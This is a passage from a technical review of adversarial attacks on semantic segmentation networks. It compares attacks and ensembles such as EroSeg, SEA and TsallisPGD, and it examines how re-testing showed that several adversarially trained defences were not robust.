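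Zhang and colleagues support the small weight on the False Region by reporting that fewer than 1% of initially wrong pixels became correct during 100 iterations of PGD on a PSPNet. But that test used ordinary cross-entropy, whose gradient is largest on wrong pixels, so it does not show how many would become correct if they had almost no weight.

RP-PGD adds a second loss term, computed on the network's internal features. It averages each class's features over the True Region to get one "prototype" per class, then raises the cosine similarity between prototypes so that the classes become harder to tell apart. The region loss has a weight of 0.75 and the prototype loss 0.25. None of the attacks in the set of ten targets internal features, so the prototype loss could plausibly find perturbations that they miss. Zhang and colleagues claim that RP-PGD converges faster and outperforms earlier attacks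 by a large margin, and they criticize SegPGD's split into correctly and incorrectly classified pixels as too coarse.

EroSeg, from Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, selects pixels by confidence, meaning the highest probability that the network gives to any class. It begins with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises the threshold as the attack proceeds:

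$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},\qquad \tau_0=0.8,\ \beta=0.8.$$

The idea is that changing the network's predictions for easily fooled pixels, often at object boundaries, will also change its predictions for their more stable neighbours, because the network relies on context. The loss is a masked cross-entropy that weights foreground pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3.

With these settings, the gradual phase is very short. The threshold is 0.91 at the first iteration, 0.98 at the third and above 0.9999 at the tenth. From then on, EroSeg is close to masked cross-entropy with a coarse class weighting, and it has the same risk of reversion. The evidence for selecting pixels by confidence is also ambiguous. Song and colleagues found that attacking only the correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect, and concluded that these pixels are stable. But the cross-entropy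 gradient of such a pixel is zero, so the attack would have had very little effect even if the pixels were fragile. Attacking them with a loss on the logits, like that of PAdam-Cos, could have distinguished the two explanations.

Song and colleagues compared EroSeg with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD on PASCAL VOC, attacking DeepLabv3 and PSPNet with 3 to 50 iterations. EroSeg gave the lowest mIoU throughout, falling below 3% by the tenth iteration. They did not test the Jensen-Shannon loss, the Croce ensemble or either form of masked cross-entropy, although the class-balanced form is the closest to EroSeg in design. The targets appear to have been normally trained networks. If so, EroSeg's margin is less impressive, because ten iterations of plain PGD already reduce the mIoU of those networks to between 8% and 9%.

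The paper's tests on defended networks instead measure whether training on EroSeg's perturbations produces a more robust network than training on those of other attacks. By most of the reported figures it does, but the strongest PGD test used only 20 iterations of cross-entropy. When the same attack ran for 100 iterations on the Cityscapes network of Gu and colleagues, the network lost more than three quarters of the mIoU it had left after 20.

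## The Segmentation Ensemble Attack and how its worst case is selected

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), by Croce and colleagues, combines attacks that use three of the losses described above: the Jensen-Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy and its class-balanced form. Its design follows AutoAttack, the ensemble for image classifiers, but SEA lacks some of AutoAttack's safeguards, and selecting the worst case is harder.

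### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein gave AutoAttack four members with fixed settings, so that anyone can run it on a new defence without tuning. Two members use APGD, the adaptive version of PGD. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. Each gradient-based run takes 100 iterations, and Square Attack can query the network up to 5,000 times. The ensemble succeeds on an image if any member causes the classifier to misclassify it.

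In its untargeted form, the DLR loss for logits $z$ and correct class $y$ is

$$\text{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot hide from this loss by producing very large logits, as it can from cross-entropy. On one published defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy and APGD with DLR left 41.2%.

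Combining the four attacks rarely lowers accuracy much below what the best one achieves alone. On 41 of the 46 non-randomised classifiers in the main results, the difference is less than one percentage point, and it never exceeds 2.2. But the best attack varies between classifiers, and the others can fail badly. On one network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89%, while the DLR attack reduced it to zero. For classifiers, the ensemble therefore mainly guards against relying on an attack that fails. Researchers still use it for this purpose. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model.

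### Adaptive steps and a shrinking radius

APGD starts with steps of 2ε and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

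SEA adds a schedule for the radius, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value. For a perturbation budget ε, it proceeds as follows.

1. Choose one of the three losses and a random starting point.
2. Run APGD for 90 iterations with a radius of 2ε.
3. Clip the best perturbation to 1.5ε and continue from there for 90 iterations.
4. Clip the best result to ε and continue for 120 iterations.
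5. Repeat with the other two losses, which gives three perturbations per image.
6. Select one of the three for each image.

With a budget of 8/255, the first stage can raise a colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. Clipping reduces this to at most 12 steps before the second stage and at most 8 before the last. The final perturbation therefore always stays within the budget, although the search passed through points outside it.

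Croce and colleagues added this schedule because attacks at the target radius sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. Larger radii eventually drove accuracy to zero, so the gradients contained useful information. A perturbation that works at a larger radius gives the final stage a better starting point than the clean image or random noise.

Radius reduction was compared with one long run at the target radius and with three restarts of 100 iterations each, on an adversarially trained network for PASCAL VOC at radii of 8/255 and 12/255. Each scheme used 300 iterations in total. Radius reduction gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss, with large improvements at 12/255, and the lowest mIoU in every case. It also lowered the worst case over all losses, so combining losses had not made up for the weaker search in the other two schemes.

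Increasing the iterations per loss from 50 to 300 made SEA substantially stronger, but increasing them to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about a further 0.1 points. Repeating the whole evaluation with three random seeds also changed the averages little, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points.

### Choosing one result per image

For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the perturbation that leaves the fewest correctly classified pixels in each image. Selecting the worst case for CmIoU is harder because the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others.

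In an example with one class and two images, image 2 is already fixed, with 90 true positives over a union of 100 pixels. One perturbation of image 1 leaves 1 true positive over a union of 10 pixels, and another leaves 2 over a union of 15.

| Result for image 1 | IoU of image 1 | Pooled IoU of both images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 0.100 | 91/110 = 0.827 |
| 2/15 | 0.133 | 92/115 = 0.800 |

The network does better on image 1 under the second perturbation, yet the pooled score is lower because the second result adds five pixels to the union but only one true positive. In general, adding $\Delta t$ true positives and $\Delta u$ union pixels lowers a pooled IoU whenever $\Delta t/\Delta u$ is below the current IoU. Here the ratio is 0.2, far below 0.827.

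If image 2 had 10 true positives over its union of 100, the pooled scores would be 0.100 and 0.104, and the first perturbation would be better for the attacker. The evaluator therefore cannot choose a perturbation for image 1 without knowing the result for image 2. With three attacks on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC, there are $3^{1449}$ possible selections, or about $10^{691}$.

Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

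1. Find the attack with the lowest CmIoU over the whole test set, and select it for every image.
2. Shuffle the images.
3. For each image in turn, check whether switching to another attack would lower CmIoU, and switch if so.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually ends after 5 to 10 rounds. It uses only the stored counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so it takes almost no compute compared with the attacks.

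With a single class, this procedure would find the best selection. Let $R=T/U$ be the current pooled IoU. A different selection with totals $T'$ and $U'$ is better for the attacker exactly when $T'-RU'<0$. That expression is a sum over images, and it equals zero for the current selection. If a better selection exists, at least one image must have a smaller term under it than under the current selection, and switching that image alone lowers the pooled IoU.

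The argument fails when the score averages several classes. Take two images, each with 50 road pixels and 50 sky pixels, and perturbations that leave 25 of each correct. CmIoU is 33.3%. Suppose each image has an alternative that leaves 36 road pixels and 15 sky pixels correct. Switching either image alone raises CmIoU to 33.5%, so the greedy search refuses. Switching both would lower it to 32.9%. (If both alternatives came from the same attack, the first step could catch this case.)

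Croce and colleagues call the endpoint a local optimum and do not estimate how far it is from the best selection. A poor selection only makes the reported mIoU higher than the lowest value the three sets of perturbations could produce, so it does not invalidate the result.

### Two versions under one name

The version with three losses dates from 2024. An earlier version, in *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), used four losses and selected results differently. Later papers use both versions, so a SEA score is ambiguous unless its version is stated. The scores below are for the same kind of adversarially trained PASCAL VOC network, with identical scores on clean images.

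| | First version | 2024 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses | Masked cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon, SegPGD's loss, masked spherical loss | Masked cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon, class-balanced masked cross-entropy |
| Iterations per image | 1,200 | 900 |
| Selection for mIoU | Lowest accuracy in each image | Greedy search on CmIoU |
| Accuracy / mIoU at 4/255 | 88.3% / 63.8% | 88.6% / 64.9% |
| Accuracy / mIoU at 8/255 | 71.2% / 37.0% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
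| Accuracy / mIoU at 12/255 | 27.4% / 8.1% | 28.1% / 5.5% |

The first version is slightly stronger on accuracy at all three budgets but uses 300 more iterations. The 2024 version is clearly stronger on mIoU at the two larger budgets but weaker at 4/255.

Part of the mIoU improvement comes from selection alone. In an ablation of the 2024 version, masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss together gave an mIoU of 35.2% at 8/255 and 6.0% at 12/255. The first version used both of these losses and two more, but lowered mIoU only to 37.0% and 8.1%. Selecting the worst case by accuracy therefore seems to have left mIoU about two points higher at each budget. Adding the class-balanced loss to the pair lowered mIoU by another 0.6 and 0.5 points. This loss is the strongest single attack on mIoU at those budgets, but it adds little when the greedy search already includes the other two.

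Halmosi and colleagues use a set of ten attacks that includes the four from the first version. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) quotes the 2024 result at 8/255 but gives the number of iterations as 100, although SEA runs 300 iterations for each loss.

### SEA against single attacks

Croce and colleagues compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD on six networks, three for PASCAL VOC and three for ADE20K, each at three budgets. SEA gave the lowest or joint lowest accuracy in all 18 settings and the lowest or joint lowest mIoU in 17. In the remaining setting, SegPGD's mIoU was 0.1 points lower than SEA's.

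The largest differences occurred on the adversarially trained PASCAL VOC network. Each cell gives accuracy and then mIoU, in percent.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
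| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 8/255, the class-balanced loss lowers accuracy only slightly more than CosPGD does, but it gives the lowest mIoU of any single attack. As expected from its weights, it attacks rare classes more strongly by attacking common ones less.

Which of the other two losses is stronger depends on the budget. When Croce and colleagues ran all three on six adversarially trained networks, the Jensen-Shannon loss gave the lowest accuracy on every network at 4/255, and masked cross-entropy did so on every network at 12/255. This matches their conjecture that masking suits large budgets, though the experiment does not test their explanation directly.

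### How much of the gain comes from combining

At 12/255, SegPGD reduces the robust PASCAL VOC network's accuracy to 45.3%, the best single SEA loss reduces it to 31.5%, and the whole ensemble reduces it to 28.1%. The better single attack accounts for 13.8 points of the 17.2-point improvement over SegPGD, and combining attacks accounts for the other 3.4. At 8/255, combining accounts for most of the improvement. The best single loss lowers accuracy 0.3 points further than SegPGD, and the ensemble lowers it another 2.2 points.

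Over all 18 settings, the best single SEA loss leaves accuracy 4.4 points lower than SegPGD on average, and combining the losses lowers it by another 1.0 point. An evaluator who could always pick the best loss in advance would therefore keep most of SEA's advantage, but in practice that is hard. For example, someone who chose the Jensen-Shannon loss at 4/255 and kept using it at 12/255 would report 38.6% accuracy, while masked cross-entropy lowers accuracy to 31.5%.

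The 13.8 points reflect a better optimiser as well as better losses. SEA's losses ran with APGD and radius reduction, while SegPGD and CosPGD ran as ordinary PGD with fixed step sizes. Croce and colleagues tuned those step sizes at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the others, including 12/255, where the gap is widest.

In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by giving every loss 300 iterations of APGD, a single random start and radius reduction. They appear to have used the same robust PASCAL VOC network, and masked cross-entropy again reduced accuracy to 31.5% at 12/255. SegPGD's loss did much better than before.

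| Attack | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SegPGD with fixed-step PGD | 74.2% | 45.3% |
| SegPGD's loss with APGD and radius reduction | 73.0% | 35.9% |
| Best single SEA loss | 73.9% | 31.5% |
| SEA | 71.7% | 28.1% |

At 12/255, about 9.4 points come from the optimiser, 4.4 from the loss and 3.4 from combining losses. At 8/255, SegPGD's loss beats each individual SEA loss when it uses the same optimiser, and SEA's lead over it shrinks to 1.3 points. CosPGD gains even more from the change of optimiser. At 12/255, accuracy under CosPGD drops from 56.6% to 34.6%, lower than under the Jensen-Shannon loss in the same conditions.

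Most of the optimiser's contribution probably comes from radius reduction rather than adaptive steps. In the first SEA paper, replacing PGD with APGD at 100 iterations lowered accuracy under SegPGD's loss only from 45.8% to 43.3% at a radius of 12/255. Adding radius reduction and 200 more iterations lowered it to 35.9%, and the comparison of schemes showed that extra iterations alone lower accuracy less.

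The optimiser matters less in some cases. On an adversarially trained ADE20K network with the UPerNet design, changing the optimiser improved the result for SegPGD's loss at 12/255 only from 5.5% to 5.3%. Masked cross-entropy reached 3.4% in the same study, so the loss accounts for most of the difference there.

The rival attacks may also have run for less time than reported. The 2024 paper gives 300 iterations for all of them, but its CosPGD accuracy and mIoU figures for two PASCAL VOC networks match, to the decimal in five of six settings, those the first version reported for CosPGD's loss with 100 iterations of APGD. Separate runs with different optimisers are unlikely to match exactly so often. If the 2024 paper reused the older figures, CosPGD had a third of the stated iterations.

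### The missing comparison at equal cost

SEA runs three attacks, so it uses 900 iterations even when each competing attack gets 300. The obvious control would be to compare SEA with three runs of masked cross-entropy from different starting points, keeping the worst result for each image. Neither version of the paper reports this test.

In the ablations, 500 iterations per loss barely improve on 300, so simply extending one run would probably not close the gap. The stability over random seeds is weaker evidence than it seems, because three runs can leave the same average accuracy while doing best on different images. An ensemble of those runs would then still beat each one.

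The first version contains a more useful comparison, though an unplanned one. Its ensemble ran six losses for 100 iterations each, without radius reduction, and took the worst case for each image. These 600 iterations left 31.9% accuracy at 12/255. Masked cross-entropy with radius reduction later reached 31.5% in 300 iterations on a network with the same clean scores. One loss with a better search therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than six losses with a weaker search, using half as many iterations.

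At 8/255, the older ensemble was still stronger than the best single loss in the 2024 version, reducing accuracy to 72.3% compared with 73.9%. Combining losses lowered accuracy by similar amounts in the two versions, 1.9 and 2.2 points. At 12/255, the gain from combining them shrank from 6.9 to 3.4 points as the individual attacks improved. At large budgets, an ensemble may therefore partly compensate for attacks that got stuck, while the gain at 8/255 seems to come more from real differences between the losses.

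A further ablation, on pairs of losses, is hard to interpret. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy alone left 31.5% accuracy, and adding the class-balanced loss gave 31.6%. Yet adding the class-balanced loss to the pair of masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon lowered accuracy from 29.4% to 28.1%. If the worst case were selected per image from one set of runs, adding a third attack to a pair could not lower accuracy more than adding it to either member alone, because on any image where it beats both, it also beats each one. The figures must therefore come from different runs or different selections, so they are not reliable evidence of what each loss adds at that budget.

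### Hidden gradients and the lack of a black-box member

Every attack in SEA uses gradients, so SEA can miss harmful perturbations when there is gradient masking, where a defence deliberately or accidentally makes gradients useless.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly for this reason. On a classifier by Xiao and colleagues with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no successful perturbation, and the stronger of the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. An ensemble of only the other three attacks would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by many percentage points.

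Croce and colleagues left adding a black-box attack to the ensemble for future work, because designing an efficient one for segmentation is a separate research problem. They argue that gradient masking is rarely an issue for adversarially trained networks. To check this, they computed perturbations on two less robust versions of Segmenter, a transformer-based segmentation network, and applied them to the robust version on ADE20K. At a radius of 12/255, accuracy was 68.3% and 57.4% under these transferred perturbations, compared with 8.9% under SEA. If the robust network's gradients had been masked, the transferred perturbations might have done more damage than SEA. But transfer between segmentation networks often fails for other reasons, so this result is only weak evidence against masking. The steady fall in accuracy at larger radii is better evidence.

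The 2024 version also dropped the masked spherical loss, the only one of the first version's four losses that avoids the softmax. It therefore has no equivalent of DLR for networks with very large logits. Adding the spherical loss back would be an easy precaution when testing an unfamiliar defence, even if it does little on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

Two recent attacks are candidates for a black-box member. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Discrete Linear Attack, which uses random search and needs only the network's predicted classes. The paper tests robustness on five models for Cityscapes and ADE20K. *SegPAR* (2026) also relies only on predictions, and explores the image class by class to use fewer queries. It is a sparse attack, which limits how many pixels change, so its results do not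 fit directly into an ensemble that limits how much each value can change. As of October 2026, no established version of SEA seems to include either attack or any other black-box method.

Computation limits how many attacks an evaluator can add to the ensemble. SEA already takes about 1.3 million forward and backward passes on the PASCAL VOC validation set. With a classifier, an evaluator can stop working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. A segmentation attack usually leaves some pixels correctly classified, so another attack might still do better, and the evaluator must run each added attack in full on almost every image.

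### Newer gradient-based alternatives

Recent work, including EroSeg by Song and colleagues, has produced more single attacks than ensembles. The attack by Matyasko and colleagues bears more directly on SEA, because it tries to get the benefit of several losses from a single run. It uses the Tsallis cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

which multiplies the ordinary cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$. The parameter $q$ controls which pixels have the most influence. By their estimate, the gradient peaks at a true-class probability of $(1-q)/(2-q)$, or 0.75 for $q=-2$ and 0.5 for $q=0$. As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. TsallisPGD raises $q$ from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it starts with pixels that are confidently correct and shifts towards less certain ones.

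Before settling on this schedule, Matyasko and colleagues ran six attacks with fixed values of $q$ and combined them by SEA's method. On the robust PASCAL VOC network at 12/255, the best fixed value reduced accuracy to 31.5%, the single run with a changing $q$ reduced it to 30.7%, and the combination reduced it to 27.2%. Changing $q$ within one run thus improved on the best fixed value by less than a fifth as much as combining separate runs did. The combination also reduced accuracy further than SEA, which left 28.1%, but it needed twice as many runs as SEA.

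TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the six single attacks in the study, on both accuracy and mIoU, but the study left out class-balanced masked cross-entropy, the SEA loss designed for mIoU. The three adversarially trained UPerNet and Segmenter networks appear in both papers, and in seven of their nine settings the class-balanced loss had already given a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD. At 12/255 on PASCAL VOC, mIoU was 6.7% with the class-balanced loss and 9.7% with TsallisPGD. TsallisPGD could replace one of SEA's two accuracy attacks, but an evaluator interested in mIoU would still want the class-balanced loss as well.

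## What attack ensembles found when defended models were tested again

Between 2021 and 2024, three research groups published adversarially trained segmentation networks that seemed to keep much of their quality under attack. Stronger attacks later reduced the earlier networks' scores to almost zero. The newest networks kept about 70% pixel accuracy, and the remaining disagreement is largely over how to score them.

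### Four training methods

PGD-AT, DDC-AT, SegPGD-AT and PIR-AT are all forms of adversarial training. They differ in which attack perturbs the training images, how many images in each batch it perturbs, and which weights training starts from.

PGD-AT, the simplest of the three methods, trains on images perturbed with three iterations of PGD. Xu, Zhao and Jia used it in 2021 as a baseline for their own method, dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), which sorts pixels into groups during the attack and adds extra branches to the network for training. In SegPGD-AT, Gu and colleagues replaced PGD with three or seven iterations of SegPGD. As first published, all three methods perturb only half of each batch.

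Croce and colleagues developed PIR-AT, short for "pre-trained ImageNet robust" adversarial training. A segmentation network usually consists of a backbone, which extracts features, and a decoder, which turns them into a segmentation map. The backbone normally comes from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. PIR-AT takes it from a classifier that is already adversarially trained, then trains the whole network on images that are all perturbed with five iterations of PGD at a radius of 4/255.

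The robust starting point mainly saves computation. An attack with $k$ iterations multiplies the computation for each training step by about $k+1$, which adds up over long adversarial training. The following scores are for a UPerNet trained on PASCAL VOC with five-iteration PGD and tested with SEA. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU.

| Starting backbone | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
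| Ordinary | 50 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust (PIR-AT) | 50 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

The ordinary backbone catches up with the robust one when trained for six times as many epochs. The choice of starting backbone matters far more when training is weak. With only two attack iterations and 50 epochs, accuracy at 4/255 was 2.6% with the ordinary backbone and 86.7% with the robust one.

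### How the first defences looked robust

Gu and colleagues reported that a PSPNet trained with seven-iteration SegPGD scored 17.0% mIoU on PASCAL VOC under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 74.5% on clean images. They tested it with 100 iterations of SegPGD, a longer run of the attack used in training. A network can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust to others, so such a test may overestimate its robustness.

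Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found this problem in PGD-AT and DDC-AT. They tested PSPNets on Cityscapes at a budget of 0.03, roughly 8/255, and added two attacks of their own. CIRA, the "cosine internal representation attack", ignores the segmentation map and pushes the backbone's features towards a random vector. CIRA+ weights that objective and ordinary cross-entropy equally. The comparison includes a third attack with an adaptive optimiser, PAdam, which uses cross-entropy alone.

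The table gives mIoU in percent. The numbers in brackets are iteration counts, and the last column is the average of each image's lowest score.

| Training | Clean | PGD (6) | PGD (120) | PAdam (120) | CIRA (120) | CIRA+ (120) | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
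| PGD-AT, half perturbed | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PGD-AT, all perturbed | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 35.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 |

DDC-AT appears to keep 40% of its clean score under PGD with six iterations. With 120 iterations it keeps only half as much, and under CIRA+ it keeps almost none. Taking the lowest score for each image across all the attacks lowers the result by only another 0.02 points, so CIRA+ alone accounts for nearly all of the drop. CIRA+ combines two objectives in one loss, and neither objective is nearly as effective on its own. Combining them did far more here than running separate attacks and choosing the strongest for each image.

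Of the two versions of PGD-AT, the one trained on half-perturbed batches scores higher under 120 iterations of PGD, although it was trained on fewer perturbed images. It scores much lower under CIRA+. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that mixed batches produce gradients that mislead PGD without making the network robust. Results from ALMAProx, which searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation, also suggest this. On many images, it found no perturbation of any size that made 99% of the pixels wrong for networks trained on half-perturbed batches, but large perturbations did so for networks trained on fully perturbed ones. Halmosi and Jelasity call their explanation speculative, and they had only a handful of networks to test it on.

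SEA led to the same conclusion about DDC-AT on a different dataset, PASCAL VOC. Croce and colleagues tested a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT and ran each individual attack for 300 iterations. The model had 92.8% clean accuracy and 76.0% clean mIoU.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CosPGD | 7.1 / 3.9 | 6.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 3.2 |
| SegPGD | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 1.3 |
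| Masked cross-entropy | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SEA | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

SegPGD reportedly still indicates robustness at 2/255, but an accuracy of 3.9% is very weak evidence of that. Any of these attacks, run for 300 iterations, would have shown that the defence was weak. SEA removes the last few points of accuracy, and masked cross-entropy alone does nearly as well.

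### Ten attacks on 22 defended networks

The broadest re-test is the 2024 study by Halmosi and colleagues. Their ensemble contains the two PAdam attacks, the four losses from the first version of SEA, and four attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation: ALMAProx, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. They ran all ten at 8/255.

The 22 networks comprise four trained with DDC-AT, eight with PGD-AT, eight with SegPGD-AT and two with PIR-AT. The first three groups cover PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on both Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. For PGD-AT and SegPGD-AT, the study includes a version trained on half-perturbed batches and one trained on fully perturbed batches. The PIR-AT networks are UPerNets for PASCAL VOC with a "tiny" and a "small" ConvNeXt backbone. (The study calls them SEA-AT, although their training used PGD and not SEA.)

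The ensemble reduced all twelve networks trained on half-perturbed batches to at most 0.51% pixel accuracy, 0.06% CmIoU and 0.12% NmIoU. Training on fully perturbed batches gave partial robustness, as these results for PSPNet on Cityscapes show. Each cell gives the clean score and then the score under attack.

| Training | Pixel accuracy | CmIoU | NmIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 | 52.6 → 0.0 |
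| DDC-AT | 92.8 → 0.0 | 63.9 → 0.0 | 51.0 → 0.0 |
| PGD-AT, half perturbed | 92.5 → 0.0 | 61.9 → 0.0 | 49.1 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT, half perturbed | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 | 47.3 → 0.0 |
| PGD-AT, all perturbed | 83.8 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 16.4 | 33.1 → 17.6 |
| SegPGD-AT, all perturbed | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 | 32.4 → 22.7 |

The two SegPGD-AT rows are the best-controlled comparison in the study, because Halmosi and colleagues trained both networks themselves and changed only the share of perturbed images. Raising that share to 100% increased robust accuracy from 0.01% to 69.8% but cut clean CmIoU almost in half. The fully perturbed network keeps about two thirds of its clean CmIoU under attack, but its clean CmIoU is poor to begin with.

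However, training only on perturbed images is not enough to make a network robust. The UPerNet that kept only 2.6% accuracy at 4/255 after two-iteration training was apparently trained this way. A network can also be robust without losing as much quality on clean images as the PSPNets did. The tiny PIR-AT network has a clean CmIoU of 72.1%, compared with 72.5% for the same architecture trained normally. It differs from the PSPNets in its backbone, starting weights and smaller training radius, and these experiments do not show which of these differences avoids the loss.

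Searching for the smallest harmful perturbation leads to the same conclusion about mixed batches. In their supplement, Halmosi and colleagues report that the DDC-AT and half-perturbed SegPGD-AT networks resist perturbations up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for a normal network. Both limits are smaller than one colour step in an ordinary image file. The other defended networks keep some robustness up to about 16/255.

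Gu and colleagues did not release their SegPGD-AT weights, so the re-test used copies that Halmosi and colleagues had trained with the original code. On PASCAL VOC, the half-perturbed PSPNet copy has a clean CmIoU of 51.6%, far below the 74.5% that Gu and colleagues reported. Some of this gap comes from the evaluation procedure. But for DDC-AT, whose weights are public, the clean scores of the two re-tests differ by only about eight points, so the SegPGD-AT copy probably also differs from the original in training, for example in the number of attack iterations. The re-test therefore shows that the training method can fail completely, but it does not prove that the original network had no robustness.

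### What the combination added

Halmosi and colleagues also report each attack separately. The following NmIoU scores are for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, with some of the weaker attacks left out.

| Attack | DDC-AT | PGD-AT, all perturbed | SegPGD-AT, all perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| DAG, smaller step | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| ALMAProx | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
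| PAdam-CE | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.03 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| SegPGD's loss | 2.81 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| All ten, lowest per image | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

On the fully perturbed PGD-AT network, the best single attack lowers the score to 17.15% and the ensemble lowers it to 15.86%. On the SegPGD-AT network, a different single attack is best, and the ensemble again lowers the score by 1.29 points more. In the supplement's per-attack results, the ensemble lowers pixel accuracy by 0.9 to 3.4 points more than the best single attack across the ten networks trained on fully perturbed batches. The difference is modest for networks with some robustness, although Halmosi and colleagues describe the ensemble as often much stronger than any member.

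Combining attacks may help even less than these small gains suggest. Together, the ten attacks can use about 2,500 iterations per image, not counting PDPGD, while the best single attack in each column used 200 or 300. As with SEA, there is no comparison at equal compute.

Like AutoAttack, the ensemble is more useful for guarding against a bad choice of attack. A tester who used only the Jensen-Shannon loss on SegPGD-AT, because it had worked best against PGD-AT, would report 25.1% instead of 21.8%. Relying on DAG with the smaller step would lead to the conclusion that DDC-AT was nearly immune.

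Halmosi and colleagues also recorded which attack gave the lowest mIoU on each image. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack did so, for PSPNets and the tiny PIR-AT network.

| Network | PAdam-CE | PAdam-Cos | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | Masked spherical | SegPGD's loss | Four smallest-perturbation attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 21.0 | 1.4 | 45.4 | 10.8 | 21.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
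| SegPGD-AT, all perturbed, Cityscapes | 66.6 | 5.6 | 14.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 38.4 | 44.0 | 16.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT, all perturbed, PASCAL VOC | 17.9 | 9.0 | 31.6 | 20.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| PIR-AT (tiny), PASCAL VOC | 8.5 | 3.9 | 45.8 | 14.6 | 1.8 | 24.9 | 0.6 |

The dataset matters as much as the defence. PAdam-CE wins on two thirds of the images for SegPGD-AT on Cityscapes, but on fewer than a fifth for the same training method on PASCAL VOC. Against the PIR-AT networks, SEA's four losses win on 87% of the images for the tiny version and 89% for the small one. (For DDC-AT the shares mean little, because nearly every competitive attack brings the score close to zero.)

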